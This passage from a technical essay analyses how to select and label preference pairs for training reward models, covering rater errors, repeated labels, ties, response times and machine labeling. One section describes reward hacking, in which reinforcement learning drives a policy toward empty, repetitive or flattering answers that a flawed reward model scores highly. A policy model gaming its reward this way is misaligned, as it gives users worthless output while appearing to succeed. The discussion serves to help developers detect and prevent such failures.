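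The theory fits preference data fairly well, since the last layer of a reward model also draws a boundary, through the differences between responses' features. Pukdee and colleagues saw such a reversal in artificial data, where wide gaps lost their advantage once pairs were plentiful. The 5,000-pair comparison in the MixDPO study uses fairly little data, so the theory predicts that easy pairs would do better there. But Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron learns from labels that are always correct. If close pairs contain more errors, a project would need more data before they became the better choice, and might never have enough.

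### Tests too coarse to show what close pairs teach

The benchmarks produce some of the conflict. On Mistral, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports that its filter beat ordinary DPO by 12 points. When the MixDPO researchers used the same filter, starting model and dataset, and ran the same benchmark with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, the filter lost to DPO by 1.2 points (3.9% against 5.1%). If a different laboratory and judge can change the result this much, a difference of two or three points between selection rules means little. The standard errors in the MixDPO study, mostly 0.4 to 1.8 points, don't show whether such a difference would recur if the models were retrained, because the benchmark calculates them from the variation between questions, not between training runs.

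A chat benchmark can also miss the harm done by filtering out hard pairs. The pairs near the point where performance peaked often involved arithmetic or translation. After *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* removed the hardest half, all four models did worse than ordinary DPO on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. Three lost between 1 and 6 points, while Mistral fell from 30.4% to 14.5%. Mistral's drop was partly due to formatting, since it often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Keeping another 10% of the pairs brought it back to 28.6%. Some of the hard pairs evidently taught, or at least preserved, a skill that AlpacaEval 2 barely measures.

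Zhang and colleagues use the average implicit margin on test pairs as one of their main measures of success, but training on easy pairs can raise this margin by inflating the scores without improving any rankings.

### Bad outputs that the reward model must still recognize

Easy pairs are also useful when developers train a policy against a reward model. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward any response the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the preference data. A reward model trained only on pairs of good responses may not have learned to give low scores to an empty answer, a repeated sentence or a page of flattery.

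Such gaps matter more the harder the policy is optimized. Suppose one response in 1,000 is broken, and the reward model mistakenly scores broken responses above all others. A single sample will be broken 0.1% of the time, the best of 16 samples 1.6% of the time, and the best of 1,000 samples 63% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs would hardly reveal the fault, because few of those pairs would include a broken response.

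Oh and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the policy whose win rate rose as its responses became empty. Almost every rater would prefer a real answer to an empty one, so a pair comparing them would have been very easy. It would also have been informative, because the reward model ranked them incorrectly.

This argument supports a varied set of easy pairs, since thousands of comparisons between refusals and harmful answers wouldn't teach a reward model to reject empty responses. Obvious failures need few human labels, but developers can't foresee every failure, so they need to sample from the policy while it trains, look for bad responses with high scores and add those to the data.

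## Weighing label consistency against information per label

A project with a fixed number of rater hours must decide which pairs to show raters, how many people should judge each pair and how much detail to ask for. Raters label easy pairs more consistently, but a label on a close pair can provide more information. The best choice depends largely on how often raters make errors and on which pairs they make them.

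### When errors are equally common on all pairs

Suppose raters flip a fraction e of their labels at random, whatever the pair. The chance of a label for A becomes q = e + (1 − 2e)p, and the Fisher information about the margin falls from p(1 − p) to

(1 − 2e)² × [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)].

The table uses an error rate of 10% and holds the feature difference fixed.

| True margin | Choice probability p | Information, no errors | Information, 10% errors | Share left |
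|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11% |

Careless errors remove the most information from easy pairs, because nearly all of it comes from the rare votes for the less popular response. Out of 100 labels on a pair with p = 0.98, about two are real minority votes. Errors add about ten more, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart.

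Careless labeling reverses the strongest result in favor of easy pairs. With a single weight to learn, an error-free label on a pair with p = 0.98 carries 3.4 times as much information as one on a pair with p = 0.65. If raters flip 10% of labels on both pairs, a label on the easy pair carries a third less information than one on the close pair. The most informative choice probability also falls from 0.92 to 0.86, which favors closer pairs.

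Reliability therefore favors easy pairs only if errors are concentrated on close pairs, and random errors would have to be very common there. If feature differences are equal, raters would need to flip about 35% of their labels on a pair with p = 0.65 before it carried as little information as an easy pair labeled without errors.

A bias that raters share does more damage. Suppose raters who struggle to decide fall back on length, which adds 1 to the margin of the longer response. If the longer response is worse, only 41% of raters would choose the better one in a pair that had p = 0.65 before the bias. Collecting more labels would make the wrong answer look more certain. On an easy pair, 95% would still choose correctly under the same bias.

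### Whether raters fall back on length or tone

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that label accuracy depends on the annotator's ability and the gap between the responses. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

The most relevant test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time if they had called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Differences in taste between people can't explain the reversals, since each person was compared only with themselves. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals on close pairs even without errors, and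 with only 75 repeated judgments the gap could be due to chance. The study still dropped the "slightly better" pairs from its experiments, keeping 291 of the 673 pairs that had a winner.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect a real preference. In one public dataset, the same person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points depending on the wording. Even people who passed attention checks were inconsistent.

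The less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, so collecting more ratings wouldn't cancel the errors. The link between inconsistency and lower scores may be partly mechanical, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters also gave scores rather than choosing between responses, and a person whose scores drift may still rank two responses the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one response is clearly better.

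The evidence on length is mixed. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators comparing mathematical solutions sometimes reached unanimous verdicts that were the opposite of what word counts would predict, which suggests that they had read the solutions. But these were clear-cut cases, so the annotators did not need to fall back on length. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal answers, tested for a length bias by regenerating the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer. Returning annotators then judged 300 of these comparisons. The paper warns that even this test may not isolate a length bias, because a better legal answer may need to be longer.

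A preference about length isn't necessarily an error either. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs by hand and found that differing tastes in verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38% of them in one dataset and 44% in another. Mistakes in the responses, which raters can miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much harm errors on close pairs could do by reversing the labels on 30% of the pairs in Anthropic's conversation data, choosing either those with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially damaging. The result also suggests that the original labels on those pairs were informative, since reversing random labels would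 only produce other random labels.

In the same paper, fifty participants picked a response and then had to justify the pick, but on some trials a researcher had swapped in the response they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps. People evidently don't hold these choices firmly, but this doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

Together, these studies make it likely that labels are less stable on close pairs than on easy ones, but none shows that errors are concentrated enough in close pairs to make those pairs less informative than easy ones.

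### Repeated labels or new pairs

One way to reduce labeling errors is to have several people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice, but this helps only a little on close pairs. If each rater has a 65% chance of picking the more popular response, the majority of three raters picks it 72% of the time, and the majority of five picks it 76% of the time.

Storing only the majority label wastes some of that effort. Three separate votes carry three times the information of one, but their majority label carries only 2.1 times as much. A majority label from five votes carries about three times as much. Standard training also treats the majority label as a single rater's vote, which inflates the margin. For the pair with p = 0.65, the best-fitting margin rises from 0.62 with one rater to 0.94 with three and 1.18 with five.

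Keeping every vote avoids both problems, but three votes on one pair give information about only one difference between responses, while three new pairs cover three. New pairs are usually a better use of the labeling budget for training data, and OpenAI's researchers chose them for the Reddit summaries. Repeated labels help more when pairs are easy and raters are careless. With a 10% error rate, one rater picks the popular response in a pair with p = 0.98 only 88% of the time, while a majority of three picks it 96% of the time.

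Repeated labels also help a project find out why raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic disagreement, which a model can learn, and lists the data, the task and the annotators as sources. If half the raters value brevity and half value detail, a majority vote overrules one group without correcting any error, and a different sample of raters might overrule the other.

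Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, the majority-label model gave its preferred response an average win probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every vote. Training on every vote made the model less confident, but it still didn't separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each response separated them better.

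The effect on accuracy depends on the test. When Fang and colleagues trained a model on MultiPref, majority labels did better than vote shares on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), where each pair has a settled answer. Vote shares did better on a benchmark of real human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%). With another dataset, HelpSteer3, vote shares did better on both benchmarks. Neither research team tested how well a model would do if the same number of labels were collected for new pairs instead.

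### Information per minute of rating

If close pairs take longer to judge, a project should divide each label's information by its rating time. With equal feature differences, a label on a pair with p = 0.65 carries 11.6 times as much information as one on a pair with p = 0.98. The close pair therefore yields more information per unit of rating time unless it takes more than 11.6 times as long to judge.

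The difference in time seems to be far smaller. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) had 300 people compare responses in blurred text that became readable only under the mouse pointer. Raters who disagreed with each other spent 338 milliseconds per word on the responses, 7% more than the 315 spent by raters who agreed. Disagreement is only a rough sign of a close pair, and the unusual interface may have hidden some of the difference. But raters have to read easy pairs too, and reading probably takes up much of the time.

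De Langis and colleagues found that people skipped more words toward the ends of responses, especially in the response they rejected. If one program in a pair has a fatal bug in its last line, the pair is easy only for raters who read that far. Some labels that suggest a close pair may therefore come from incomplete reading.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends labeling pairs with small predicted margins and spending more of the budget in early rounds. Its experiments used simulated raters and assumed that every pair costs the same to label, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. A team that knows what a minute of rating costs could also use Bıyık and colleagues' rule, which is to stop when every remaining question costs more than its information is worth.

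### Graded answers and ties

Raters who have already read two responses can also say how much better one is than the other, with little extra effort. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, analyze labels such as "slightly better" and "same." They convert each label to a number from 0 to 1 and assume that the average across raters equals the share of people who prefer response A.

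Suppose that share is 80%. Forced choices give a 1 in 80% of cases and a 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If raters can also answer "tie", scored as 0.5, they might answer "A" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. The paper proves that, under its assumption, graded labels never give a model more opportunity to fit noise than forced choices do.

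The researchers tested this with labels simulated from a large reward model's predictions. The table shows the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench.

| Answers available | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two (forced choice) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

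Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were less than a point.

Real raters would probably gain less than the simulated ones. In the simulation, if 80% of people would prefer A, the pair is labeled "A" or "tie" but never "B," as if each rater knew which side the majority was on. But Zhang and colleagues found that on 11% of MultiPref pairs, annotators called opposite responses significantly better. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This makes the label precise, but raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

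A separate experiment held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With up to 75% ties, accuracy on RewardBench stayed within two points of accuracy without ties. This is a good reason to keep ties. Meta discarded them for Llama 3, along with all but the two strongest levels of preference. With only ties, accuracy fell below 50%, since a model that gives every response the same score fits them perfectly.

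### Preference strength from response times and agreement

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a project might infer preference strength from response times without asking raters for it. *ResponseRank* sorts pairs by how quickly the rater answered and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the faster choices. It compares times only within one rater's answers, because people work at different speeds. It also uses only the order of the times, so one long interruption has little effect.

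In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary training. On MultiPref, response times didn't help, possibly because raters also had to grade and explain their choices, which made the recorded times longer. Using raters' stated preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points.

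The signal that worked reduced the number of pairs needed by about 30%, but it required four annotations per pair, so a set of 7,000 pairs would need 28,000 labels. The experiment didn't compare this with labeling 28,000 different pairs once each, though a project with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two.

### Machine labels for obvious pairs

Language models can label obvious pairs cheaply, which would leave people free to judge the close ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided the work somewhat differently to build a set of 40 million pairs.

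People first verified a small set of labels. The researchers trained a reward model on machine-labeled pairs and tested it on the verified ones. For each verified pair, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs, retrieving more when the reward model had been wrong or unsure. Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the researchers moved on to tens of millions of other pairs. They kept a pair without further checks if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and had language models judge the rest.

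This process concentrates on pairs whose labels the reward model can't predict, whether or not people find them close. It also lets some errors through, because if the existing label on an evenly matched pair is random, the reward model's prediction will match it about half the time, and the pair then stays in the data as if someone had confirmed the label.

In a single-round test, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for filtering by language models alone. Another test varied the resources available to the human annotators.

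| Human annotation | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With guidelines, search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

People who only read the two responses added little. Most of the gain came when they could look up facts and have code run. Some pairs look close only because raters can't tell which answer is correct, and checking turns them into easy pairs with the right label. This raises agreement without discarding any pairs, although the paper doesn't report how much longer the checks took.

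### Easy pairs as a check on raters

On an easy pair, almost every minority vote is an error, so a project can mix in some easy pairs to measure how careful its raters are. If raters err on 10% of labels, the project can estimate that rate to within about three percentage points from 400 labels on easy pairs. It can then correct for the errors when training the model, or retrain the raters who make them.

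Passing these checks shows that a rater is paying attention, but some raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. To measure whether a rater's judgments of close pairs are stable, a project has to show that rater some close pairs twice, several days apart.

Easy pairs also belong in the training data when the reward model still gets them wrong, but developers can often create these pairs themselves and save rating time for pairs whose labels they don't already know.

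### How to compare two rating formats

To compare forced choice with a new format, such as one with a skip button, a project should show the same pairs to two randomly assigned groups of raters and report agreement separately for close, intermediate and easy pairs. A separate panel should sort the pairs into these bands, because using votes from the formats under test would make some pairs look easier by chance. The panel needs to be large, because if 65% of raters prefer the same response (p = 0.65), a panel of five will still be unanimous on about 12% of such pairs and wrongly class them as easy. For each band, the project should also report how many pairs raters skipped or called a tie, and how the agreement figure counts them.

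Agreement alone isn't enough to tell which format produces better training data, so the project should also train one reward model on each format's labels. Each set of labels should come from the same number of rater hours, including time spent on pairs that raters read and then skipped. If one format takes twice as long per pair, its reward model should get half as many pairs.

The test should include close held-out pairs selected independently of both formats, with enough votes on each to identify the majority's choice. If 65% of the rater population prefers one response, a majority of 21 raters will pick it about 92% of the time. With only one label per test pair, even a perfect reward model would match just 65% of the labels on such pairs.

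A small test set could miss a real difference between the formats. When Wu reversed a random 10% of training labels, ordinary pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, while the standard error of one model's accuracy on 1,000 close test pairs is about 1.5 points. The project should therefore report the uncertainty and repeat the training with several random seeds.
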